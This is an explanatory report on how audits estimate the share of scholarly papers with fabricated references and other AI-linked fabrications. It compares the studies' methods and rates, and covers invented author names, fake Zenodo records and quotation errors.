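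The company GPTZero also sells a reference checker, and its staff scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 cases from just over 50 papers. They count mistakes that a language model would typically make, including reworded titles and extra or missing authors, but not obvious misspellings. Some entries look like unfinished templates, with authors such as "Firstname Lastname" or an arXiv number ending in "XXXX". Others are less clear-cut, and after publication one listed paper's authors explained which real work they had meant to cite.

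| Audit | Papers | What counted | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 | No such work, or a similar work with at least two key details wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues | 353 in 2025 | Cited title absent from the cited place, including reworded titles | None in 2021, 3.7% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 | Untraceable work or seriously wrong details | 0.85% in 2020, 1.61% in 2025 |
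| Russinovich and colleagues | Four conferences | No such work, or most of the identity wrong because of the author list | About 5% with two or more, at two conferences in 2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 | Errors typical of language models, confirmed by a person | About 1% |

The last two rows both include NeurIPS 2025, but one gives about 5% and the other about 1%. The 1% is a minimum, because Shmatko and colleagues listed only confirmed cases and wrote that there were hundreds more. The 5% includes references that a program judged likely to be false. A paper needed two such references to count, so the share of papers with at least one must be at least as high.

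How a study defines a bad reference also affects how much of its rate to attribute to AI. Xu and colleagues counted serious human errors as well as untraceable works. The share of papers with such a reference was already 0.85% in 2020 and averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. If 0.89% is a fair baseline, the 2025 rate was 0.72 percentage points above it, and more than half of that year's affected papers would have had such a reference even without the rise. By contrast, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, counted a reference only if it contained verifiably fabricated details, so a reference that merely left out the authors or venue did not qualify.

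Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that their program had accepted, to see whether it had missed any invalid ones. They found none and took this as a sign of high sensitivity. But a sample of 400 with no invalid references only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.75% of accepted references are invalid. Among 2.2 million references, that allows up to about 16,000 missed cases, compared with the 739 they confirmed.

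### A rate or a list of papers

The excess method gets around the problem of specificity that makes individual flags so unreliable. In the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen formula, false alarms contribute a fixed amount, 1 − specificity, to the observed rate. Subtracting the baseline cancels that amount and leaves

rise in the observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × rise in the true rate

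Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't need to know what share of genuine references their program failed to match, as long as that share stayed constant. Since the bracket cannot exceed 1, the observed rise is no larger than the true one.

But a small change in that share would greatly affect the estimate. If the program failed to match 1% of genuine references in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, perhaps because the indexes were slow to add new papers, the observed rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points even with no fabricated references. That is about the size of the estimated excess on bioRxiv. The SSRN excess is nine times as large and would be much harder to explain this way.

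Case-by-case checking needs almost perfect specificity, which researchers achieve by discarding doubtful cases. This lowers sensitivity by an unknown amount. The two methods give very different estimates for PubMed Central. With about 51 references per paper, an excess of 0.27% in August 2025 means roughly 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. The *Lancet* audit found about 0.5 per 100 papers in the last quarter of that year, less than a twentieth as many.

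Sakai and colleagues published enough detail to try both approaches on the same papers. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, an excess of 3.8 percentage points over 2024. The share with a fabricated reference confirmed by hand rose by 2.3 points. These two estimates are much closer than the ones for PubMed Central. Some of the gap may be fabrications that the reviewers were too cautious to confirm, and some may come from changes in parsing or in what authors cite.

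Editors need the case-by-case method to identify which papers to correct. Conference organisers have started to use it before publication. According to Badalova and Mayr, final checks at ACL 2026 found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

### Other explanations for the rise

Topaz and colleagues acknowledged that changes in indexing could have contributed to the increase they found. Bienz and colleagues provide the best evidence that such changes are not the main cause, because they looked in the cited volumes themselves, and slow indexing cannot explain why a paper is missing from its own volume. Zhao and colleagues also found the increase in four archives that store and parse references differently, so a fault in one archive's software cannot explain it.

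Reference software and search engines are a more plausible source of some errors. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited the same incorrect title for AugMix, a well-known method, and traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review. In their survey of researchers, 72.6% said they mainly got reference details from Google Scholar's "cite" button. Someone who copies an entry from there can publish a false reference without using a chatbot. But copying spreads existing errors and does not explain where so many new ones came from. It could also make models seem to introduce new fabrications faster than they do.

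Paper mills are clearly responsible for some cases. CIDRAP reports that two authors shared 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the cases were concentrated among large open-access publishers, where other researchers have found paper mills to be most active. However, his audit covered only open-access papers, so it could not compare these publishers with subscription journals. Mills don't obviously account for the many papers with a single false reference, or for those at selective conferences. Mills can also use language models to write their papers, so they are not really an alternative explanation to AI.

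The timing supports a role for language models, but the steepest growth began about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Topaz and colleagues pointed to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. That delay is too short to explain the gap, because a paper submitted in early 2023 would have appeared by the autumn. It also cannot explain why the rise was steepest from mid-2024 on arXiv, where papers appear without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the change came when chatbots gained web search and tools began to assemble bibliographies automatically. This fits the dates, but the audits contain no record of which tools authors used.

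Authors' disclosures do not fill that gap. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to declare their use of generative AI, but nobody declared using it for references. One paper cited a genuine source through a link ending in a tag that identified ChatGPT as the link's origin. Its authors had declared using AI only to correct their grammar.

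## Checking a sample by hand, and why the counts differ

In nearly all of these audits, people checked only what a program had flagged. Sakai and colleagues, for example, checked the 2,950 conference papers with at least one unmatched reference but none of the other 14,892. Their count is a minimum because nobody checked the references that the program had accepted or failed to extract. To estimate prevalence, including the cases a program misses, researchers need a sample in which every paper has a known chance of selection, whether or not it looks suspicious.

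### Drawing the sample

Researchers can extend a sample's rate to the whole collection only if they selected the sample at random. In Badalova and Mayr's test set, 33 of the 104 references were faulty, and 26 of those came from one document. But Badalova and Mayr had picked documents with fabricated references to test software, so their figure can't be used to estimate how common such references are.

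The checkers also need to agree on what counts as a fabricated reference before they start. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references that GPTZero had listed from NeurIPS papers. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which tests a checking tool on the same list, 66 were total fabrications and 27 were real references with some details corrupted. An auditor who counts only nonexistent works would leave out about a third of the list.

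Ideally, the checkers don't know which papers a tool has flagged, since someone who expects a fake may stop searching too early. In *Fabricated citations*, the letter that reports the *Lancet* audit, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a masked validation in which three reviewers independently judged 500 entries. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 and explain it as agreement in about seven of every ten cases. But kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

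kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer called 91% of the entries fabricated, in line with the audit's precision, two reviewers would agree by chance on 0.91² + 0.09², or 84%, of them. A kappa of 0.71 then means that they agreed on about 95% of entries, much more than the 71% it could be mistaken for. Still, the 5% on which they disagreed is large compared with the 9% that turned out to be false alarms.

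A careful hand check can still miss fabrications, and those it misses make the sample's rate too low. Topaz told Lin Zichen (2026), in an interview titled *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he got the idea for the audit from his own near miss. A chatbot he had asked to polish a commentary added a fabricated reference. He knew the risk and had checked every reference, but he did not catch this one until the journal's editor questioned it.

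The published rate should come with an interval, though the interval covers only sampling error. İlter gave a 95% interval of 16.0% to 18.0% for the share of references in AI surveys that were unmatched. Most of the unmatched references were real works with garbled text, so the interval does not describe the share that were fabricated. It was also too narrow for the unmatched share, because it was calculated as if the 5,514 references were independent. They came from only 50 papers, whose unmatched shares ranged from 0% to 58.8%. The standard deviation between papers was 14.1 percentage points, so the standard error of the average paper's share is 14.1/√50, or 2.0 points. Around the average of 16.5%, that gives a 95% interval of about 12.6% to 20.4%.

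### How many papers a rare rate takes

Suppose the true share of affected papers is 0.3%, which lies between the *Lancet* audit's figures for 2025 and early 2026. For a rate p and a margin of error d on either side, a 95% interval takes about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

papers. A margin of 0.1 percentage points, which gives an interval from 0.2% to 0.4%, takes about 11,500 papers. A margin of 0.03 points takes about 128,000. With only 1,000 papers, a team would expect to find three affected ones, and three cases are compatible with any true rate from 0.06% to 0.9%.

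The 11,500 papers would contain nearly 590,000 references if they had about 51 each, as papers in PubMed Central do. At one minute per reference, checking them all by hand would take one person almost five years of full-time work.

Small samples will often contain no cases at all. If a share p of papers is affected, the chance that n random papers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.3%, a team that checks 230 papers has an even chance of finding nothing. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

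highest plausible rate = 3 / n

so zero cases in 1,000 papers allow the team to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%. Bienz and colleagues found no fabricated references in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences. If those proceedings held about 350 papers, as the 2025 ones did, then the rate in similar papers from that time could still have been as high as 0.9%.

### Checking some of every risk level

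*Two-phase sampling* cuts the work by using a tool to decide how thoroughly to check each group of papers. Researchers draw a random sample, run the tool on all of it and sort the papers into risk levels. People then check a random share of every level, including the papers that look clean. If a level contains N papers and people find x affected ones among the n they check, the estimate for that level is N × x/n, and the total is the sum over all levels:

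affected papers = Σ N × (x / n)

A poor tool doesn't bias this estimate, but it widens the interval because it leaves more of the affected papers in the low-risk level, where people check only a small fraction. The method also avoids the main weakness of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which usually has to use error rates measured on some other collection. The estimate still depends on the human checkers being right.

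A few teams have checked some of what their software accepted. Xu and colleagues checked 400 such references, too few to rule out thousands of missed cases. The candidates in *Testing Our Foundations* included references that the software had matched but human coders had marked as suspicious.

### The *Nature* and Grounded AI study

Naddaf and Quill's analysis, published in *Nature* in April 2026, comes close to a two-phase design. Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from each of five publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley). The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers. The company's tool, Veracity, searched for the closest match to each reference and flagged major problems, such as a wrong title or missing authors.

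Each publication then got a risk score based on how many major problems it had and how likely it was that AI had caused them. To learn which errors are typical of AI, the company had two models write 20,000 synthetic papers. *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 publications with the highest scores by following links and searching the web and the cited journals' archives. They found that 65 cited at least one publication that did not seem to exist, while 22 had been flagged over genuine references. The other 13 remained unclear, in some cases because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

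Sixty-five in 4,000 is about 1.6%. Applying that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives about 114,000, which Naddaf and Quill report as more than 110,000. Chance error alone would give a range of about 86,000 to 141,000.

The 1.6% is the minimum rate for the sample, because the roughly 3,900 unchecked publications and the 13 unclear ones are all counted as having no invalid references. Naddaf and Quill note that the tool found some risk in a few hundred of the unchecked publications, and that more manual checking would probably have found more cases. If all 13 unclear publications had invalid references, the rate would be just under 2%.

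The table shows what a random check of the remainder could add. Only the top row comes from the study, and the other numbers are invented.

| Risk level | Publications | Checked by hand | With an invalid reference | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 100 | 65 | 65 |
| Some risk (invented) | 300 | 100 | 15 | 45 |
| Low (invented) | 3,600 | 300 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 4,000 | 500 | 81 | 122 |

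In this example the rate is 3.1%, nearly twice the published figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk level, where the checkers found one case among 300, so the full 3,600 could contain anywhere from one to about 66. Even if the checkers had found none, that level could contain up to 36.

The most efficient way to estimate a total is to make the number of checks in each level proportional to N × √(r × (1 − r)), where N is the number of publications in that level and r is the rate. With the rates in the table, more than half of the checks should go to low-risk publications, although almost all of these would be clean. *Nature*'s reporters did the opposite. This suits journalists looking for confirmed cases, but it leaves the total unknown.

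The equal quotas also affect the result, because they make a small publisher count as much as a large one. To correct for this, researchers weight each publisher by its output:

overall rate = Σ (publisher's share of all publications × publisher's rate)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one publisher produces 600,000 papers a year, of which 1% are affected, and another produces 60,000, of which 4% are. Sampling the two equally would give an average of 2.5%, but the true combined rate is 8,400/660,000, or 1.3%. Naddaf and Quill saw no clear trend across the five publishers, so weighting by output may not change their figure much. But with an average of only 13 confirmed publications per publisher, a real twofold difference between two publishers could easily look like chance.

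Weighting cannot correct for publishers that had no chance of being sampled, and the figure of 110,000 assumes their rate matches that of the five large publishers. Kathryn Weber-Boer, director of scientometrics at Digital Science, told *Nature* that the true number is almost certainly higher, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references. She is probably right, if only because 1.6% is already too low for the publishers in the sample.

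### Putting the counts in one unit

Some of the published rates are shares of references and others are shares of papers, so they look more different than they are. The table converts them to numbers per 10,000 papers.

| Source | Papers | Affected papers | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2025 | 22 | 51 (last quarter) |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | 36 | 57 |
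| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | At least 160 | Not reported |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | At least 109 | At least 207 |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | Not reported | 1,170 |
| Zhao and colleagues | bioRxiv, August 2025 | Not reported | 1,700 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Not reported | 1,390 |

Because reference lists differ in length, a repository with a lower share of fabricated references can still have more of them per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.21% of references in bioRxiv were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central. But bioRxiv papers had about 81 references each and PubMed Central papers about 51, so the estimated number of fabricated references per paper is higher for bioRxiv.

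The two estimates for PubMed Central are hard to reconcile. At 51.3 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% comes to about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 24 times the *Lancet* figure for early 2026, even though the *Lancet* figure covers a period half a year later and the trend was rising.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. Badalova and Mayr's comparison of the two audits describes the *Lancet* references as having "a DOI or PubMed ID", but according to the *Lancet* letter, Topaz and colleagues kept only those with a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no PubMed number of its own, so their system could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried an invented number or one belonging to another paper.

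The letter describes the 28.5 million excluded references, about 11.5 per paper, as mostly websites, books and other non-indexed sources. If they contained fabrications at the same rate as the references the system checked, the *Lancet* count would rise only from 57 to 74 per 10,000 papers. About 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated to close the whole gap. That is 80 times the rate among the checked references, but it is not implausible, because fabricated references would tend to end up in the excluded group.

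Both teams counted only references whose titles did not exist, but they could treat a reworded title differently. Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", probably a loose version of a longer, real title, which they class as a reference error. Zhao and colleagues' program might fail to match such a title. Before language models, these failures were part of the baseline, but if chatbots now reword more titles while formatting reference lists, the extra failures count towards the excess.

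Drift in the baseline could also inflate the excess. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would add about 510 false cases per 10,000 papers, nine times the *Lancet* count.

The *Lancet* audit's filters may have discarded an unknown number of real fabrications. Removing the remaining false alarms would lower its count by only about a tenth.

Counting papers instead of references makes the gap much smaller. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. PubMed Central was probably near the bottom of that range, because it had the smallest increases in both lightly and heavily affected papers. Two points would be 200 papers per 10,000, about six times the *Lancet* figure of 36.

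But if only 200 papers contained all 1,390 fabricated references, they would average about seven each. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that most of the increase came from papers with a small share of unmatched references. Part of the explanation may be that many papers already had an ordinary unmatched reference. Adding a fabricated one to such a paper would not change the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference.

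The *Nature* analysis provides a rough check on both. Its floor of 160 affected publications per 10,000 is about seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year and close to the 200 implied by Zhao and colleagues' data. At the *Lancet* audit's average of 1.44 fabricated references per affected publication, that floor would mean about 230 fabricated references per 10,000 publications. The *Nature* sample included fields other than biomedicine, where rates may be higher, but field alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. The *Lancet* audit therefore probably missed most of the fabricated references in PubMed Central, though its rising trend can still be right. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be several times too high and still be well above the *Lancet* count.

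A fairly small audit could test this if it sampled single references instead of whole papers. Among 3,000 random references from PubMed Central papers of August 2025, we would expect about eight fabricated ones at Zhao and colleagues' rate and less than one at the *Lancet* rate. A program could match all but about 50 of the 3,000, going by the 1.54% that Zhao and colleagues left unmatched across their four archives before the final Google Scholar search, so people would need to check only those 50. Unclear cases would make the result harder to interpret. If 13% of the 50 stayed unresolved, as in the *Nature* check, there would be six or seven of them, nearly as many as the eight fabrications expected at Zhao and colleagues' rate.

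### Submissions and published papers

Rates among submitted manuscripts are much higher than any of these. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI said his company's tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion of them.

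Zhao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Both findings can be true if journals keep fabrications out mostly by rejecting whole manuscripts, because Zhao and colleagues could follow only preprints that a journal had accepted. Their arXiv data fit this explanation. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through moderation.

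### Estimating what two audits both missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a later catch has tags. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also work with two independent audits of the same papers. Suppose one audit finds a cases, another finds b cases, and m cases appear on both lists. Then m/a estimates the other audit's sensitivity, and dividing b by this sensitivity gives the total:

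total = b / (m / a) = a × b / m

Suppose, for example, that one audit lists 200 fabricated references, a second lists 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second audit found 60 of the first audit's 200, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all fabricated references, there are 150/0.30, or 500, in total. The two lists together contain 290 different references, so both audits missed about 210.

The calculation assumes that an audit is no more likely to catch a fabricated reference that the other audit caught than one the other missed. In practice it probably is, because some fabrications are conspicuous to any checker. Suppose 500 of 1,000 fabricated references are conspicuous, and each audit catches 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Each audit then lists 350 references, and about 185 appear on both lists. The estimate is 350 × 350/185, or about 660, which is a third too low. If no checker could catch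 the less conspicuous half, the estimate would be only 500.

Reference checkers share many blind spots because they often extract references from PDFs with the same software and search the same indexes. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Both their program and the *Lancet* system used Google Scholar as a final check, so both could accept the same fabrications.

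The test in *Hallucination Detector* is an extreme case of this problem. It used 100 references that GPTZero had listed because its own automated search could not verify them and human checkers agreed. The paper's tool classed 66 of them as likely hallucinated and 28 as partly matching, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%. This result is little evidence of how the tool would handle fabrications that such a search accepts.

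False alarms push the estimate the other way. Two programs that make different mistakes will rarely flag the same genuine reference, so false alarms lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. In Badalova and Mayr's test, one checker flagged 53 of 71 genuine references. People would have to remove false alarms from both lists before comparing them.

The NeurIPS 2025 papers would be a natural choice for trying the method, since GPTZero and Russinovich and colleagues have both checked them. The two teams counted different kinds of error, so they would first have to agree on which kinds to count.

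A full comparison is impossible for PubMed Central because the excess method doesn't identify which unmatched references are fabricated. But Zhao and colleagues sampled a random tenth of the archive's recent papers, so their sample should contain some of the 4,046 references on the *Lancet* list. The share of these that their program failed to match would estimate the program's sensitivity, at least for fabricated references that carry a PubMed number.

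## Invented authors, data and papers that reference checks miss

A reference audit will pass a paper with real references even if a model invented its authors, data or results. No index lists genuine datasets or people the way PubMed lists genuine articles, so researchers looking for these fabrications mostly depend on traces that models happen to leave. The most distinctive trace so far is a small set of names.

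### Invented authors

Language models tend to reuse a few names when asked for a fictional scientist whose name isn't specified. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, measured this in about 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, using sets of 30 prompts that asked for one expert, a pair or a trio. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named its lone expert Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time.

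The prompts for pairs test whether a model also links its favourite names to each other. If it picked them independently, then

expected pair rate = rate of the first name × rate of the second name

In Claude Sonnet 4's answers, Elena Vasquez appeared 60% of the time and Marcus Chen 30%, so by chance they would appear together in 18%. They appeared together in 23%, or seven answers compared with an expected 5.4, which is weak evidence of a link. The evidence is better for Claude Opus 4, with 20% observed and 10% expected. Across all nine Claude versions, the pair appeared 26 times, about twice as often as expected from their separate rates. So the link is real, but weaker than the paper suggests when it says such rates "far exceed chance".

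Searching for "Marcus Chen" and "Elena Vasquez" together should detect AI-written pages with far fewer false alarms than searching for one name. Many real people are called Marcus Chen, but few pages would mention both names unless a model had written them.

To see whether such names were spreading in academic material, Brzozowski and Chung counted the ResearchGate pages on which the surnames the models generate most often appeared together. As a control, they ran the same search for ordinary surnames from similar regions, such as Ramirez and Ivanova. The control names appeared on between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The models' names started at a similar level, began to rise sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. A change in how Google indexes the site would have affected both groups.

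Brzozowski and Chung made their largest find by searching for journals instead of names. They searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a DOI. They looked for two journal titles that had appeared alongside the invented authors and have no entry in Crossref. Of the 1,661 records they found, six were genuine papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 listed one of the nonexistent journals, and none linked to a publisher's version. The uploaders had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the registration agency's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026.

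Because these DOIs are real, a program that only checks whether a DOI leads to a matching record would accept citations to these papers. Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them by May 2026, but any index that collects DOI records automatically could add them.

The records also show that a name search catches little. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, but a search for her name would have missed more than 95% of the records, since she was on only 77 of the 1,655. The next most frequent, Liam Chen, was not among the names that the models favoured in the experiment. Newer models also use the old favourites less, with Elena Vasquez appearing in only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10% of Claude Opus 4.7's. A name search also can't find a paper whose uploader typed in more ordinary names.

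The 1,655 records share a format and were uploaded in a burst, so they probably come from one automated operation, and they don't show how common such records are on Zenodo or any other archive. A name that models favour is fairly good evidence that a model was involved, though Brzozowski and Chung could not rule out that some of the names belong to real researchers. Identifying which model is harder, and Brzozowski told 404 Media, for *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that the names may soon no longer distinguish between models because all developers now collect training text that contains them.

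### Fake preprints with real references

Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found another group of invented authors when she checked who had cited her. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, one of the citing papers was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. None of its six authors existed, although three had the same affiliations as O'Brien and her co-authors. Its reference list included many real papers unrelated to its subject, and one researcher's work appeared especially often.

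Grischa Liebel, one of the co-authors, looked at a 2025 conference submission by that researcher, which then had 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. Fifteen were from fake papers on SSRN. Liebel searched for technical terms that a paraphrasing model would be unlikely to change, and found the articles these papers were plagiarised from. SSRN has since removed all 15. The researcher who gained most from the citations denies any involvement and says he had reported the papers himself. Liebel acknowledged that someone could post such papers to discredit a colleague.

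A reference check would not catch these papers, because they were written to cite real work. The count of 15 also covers only the fakes on one server that cited one conference submission. Auditing a sample of papers could provide a rate for invented authors, since a checker can ask a university whether it employs the person named. This method would miss papers that use a real researcher's name without permission, unless the checker also contacted the researcher.

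### Leftover chatbot phrases

Some authors paste a chatbot's answer into a manuscript without removing its remarks to the user. A paper in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* opened with "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing* lists such cases, using a search strategy that Cabanac developed. It also recommends Academ-AI, a larger collection that Alex Glynn maintains.

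The signal is excellent evidence that a model was involved, at least after excluding papers that quote chatbots because they study them. But it misses many cases, because an author can find and remove it in a single read. An analysis of Academ-AI covered its first 768 examples. Gray estimates from vocabulary that roughly 730,000 articles from 2024 alone were AI-assisted, about 950 for every example in that analysis.

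Counting phrases by year also has problems. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports a search of four publication databases for "as of my last knowledge update", which appeared once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can hardly explain the 2022 count unless the databases dated many of the papers too early. The magazine also notes that its search could not exclude studies of AI models and that the databases contain more than peer-reviewed articles.

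A leftover chatbot phrase doesn't show that anything in a paper is false, but it can prompt a closer look. The reference list of one *PLOS ONE* article contained the words "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. When the journal examined the list, 18 of its 76 references appeared not to exist. Those 18 might have gone unnoticed if the authors had removed the phrase.

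### Real papers that do not support the claim

A citation can also be false when the cited work exists. Researchers call it a *quotation error* when the source does not support what the citing author attributes to it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which people compared about 32,000 citations with their sources. They found errors in 16.9% of citations (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and major errors in 8.0%. In one major error, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors include reporting "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients.

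The rate of inaccurate citations, like the rate of fabricated references, depends on the unit counted. Authors often cite one source for more than one claim, with an average of about 1.6 claims per source in the studies that reported it. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* estimates that 14.5% of cited claims are inaccurate, but dividing the number of errors by the number of references gives 24.1%. Many earlier studies reported errors per reference as though it were the percentage of claims that were inaccurate.

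The studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled cover citations from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not change over that time, so they provide a baseline almost unaffected by chatbots. Major quotation errors were about 30 times as common as Zhao and colleagues' estimated excess of fabricated references in PubMed Central. Readers of medical papers have therefore long been far more likely to meet a real source that does not support the claim than a source that does not exist.

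There does not seem to be a comparable rate for papers written since then, and detecting a small increase over a high baseline takes many checks. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in major errors from 8% to 9%, readers would have to check about 12,000 citations from before ChatGPT and another 12,000 from after. They would need even more if errors cluster within papers. All the studies that Baethge and Jergas found, spanning four decades, checked only about 32,000 citations in total.

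The closest available evidence comes from what models write when asked directly. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real works that three models gave while answering open biomedical questions. One AI grader judged that 37.4% of the cited works supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second AI grader put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both figures are somewhat above the human rate of major errors, but the standards differ, and authors may correct some of these citations before publication. By the first grader's count, the share of wrong papers was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6.

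Programs have trouble with this check because a source can share a claim's topic and vocabulary without supporting it. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen-7B, that labelled 87% of test claims as supported. One was that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months of age, though the source's abstract only mentioned the topic and gave neither number. Further training reduced the problem. Larger models did better from the start but still made many mistakes.

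*RefVerifier* (2026) points out that a claim may match the scientific consensus while the cited paper says nothing about it, so checking whether the claim is true is also not enough. Its tool therefore helps a human reviewer find the relevant passages and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. Even a correct verdict would not show whether a model caused the error, since people made this mistake for decades without using one.

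### Invented data, images and results

Fabricated data are the hardest to count, because readers usually see only the summary that the authors publish. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* shows how a model can introduce such data without the author's knowledge. It compared human researchers' analyses of interviews and documents with analyses by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The human researchers' quotes were typically word for word, but more than half of Copilot's were altered or were partly or wholly absent from the data. Readers of a published article could not discover this without the transcripts, which researchers often have to keep confidential.

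AI-generated images are recognizable only when they are absurd or the authors admit how they made them. For example, Scientific American mentions a published diagram of a rodent with bizarre anatomy. Much image screening looks for duplicated or spliced pictures, so it can miss a newly generated microscope image, which need not copy anything.

Paper-mill counts are much larger but include both human and machine work. Lacsina, in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, reports that a screening tool flagged 250,000 studies for signs linked to paper mills. Mills were selling papers long before ChatGPT, so this total can't be used to estimate AI-fabricated content. A mill's paper may also contain data that a person made up, whether or not a model wrote the prose.

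Another approach is to look for mistakes within the paper itself. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading AI venues for objective errors, such as wrong calculations, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text. A second pass removed doubtful cases. The program found an average of 4.66 errors per paper and at least one error in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how readers interpret the results.

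The researchers checked 316 of the program's flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the program caught 60% of them. If both rates hold throughout the collection, the true average is

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5 errors per paper

This is only a rough correction, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. The number of errors counted could therefore more than double depending on which checker is used. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

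At the NeurIPS conference, the average rose from 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices cannot explain all of this increase, because Bianchi and colleagues also found one when they checked only the first ten pages. At another conference, ICLR, the average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, while submissions grew almost twentyfold between 2018 and 2026. The study doesn't separate human errors from those a model introduced, and haste and overloaded reviewers could produce the same trend as careless use of chatbots.

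The method also misses the most worrying fabrications. If a model invents a dataset and calculates every average from it correctly, the program has no contradiction to find. Only the raw data, laboratory records or a failed replication would expose the fabrication, and these would seldom show whether a model or a person had invented the numbers.

### Fabricated references as a sign of other fabrication

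Several known cases suggest that fabricated references indicate fabricated data, which is much harder to find. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the authors had also used AI to generate a figure, against the journal's rules. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper with fabricated references in May and said there was evidence that someone had manipulated the paper's peer review. Two other authors published 11 papers together in one journal, and the papers were suspicious both for their fabricated references and for covering such unrelated subjects.

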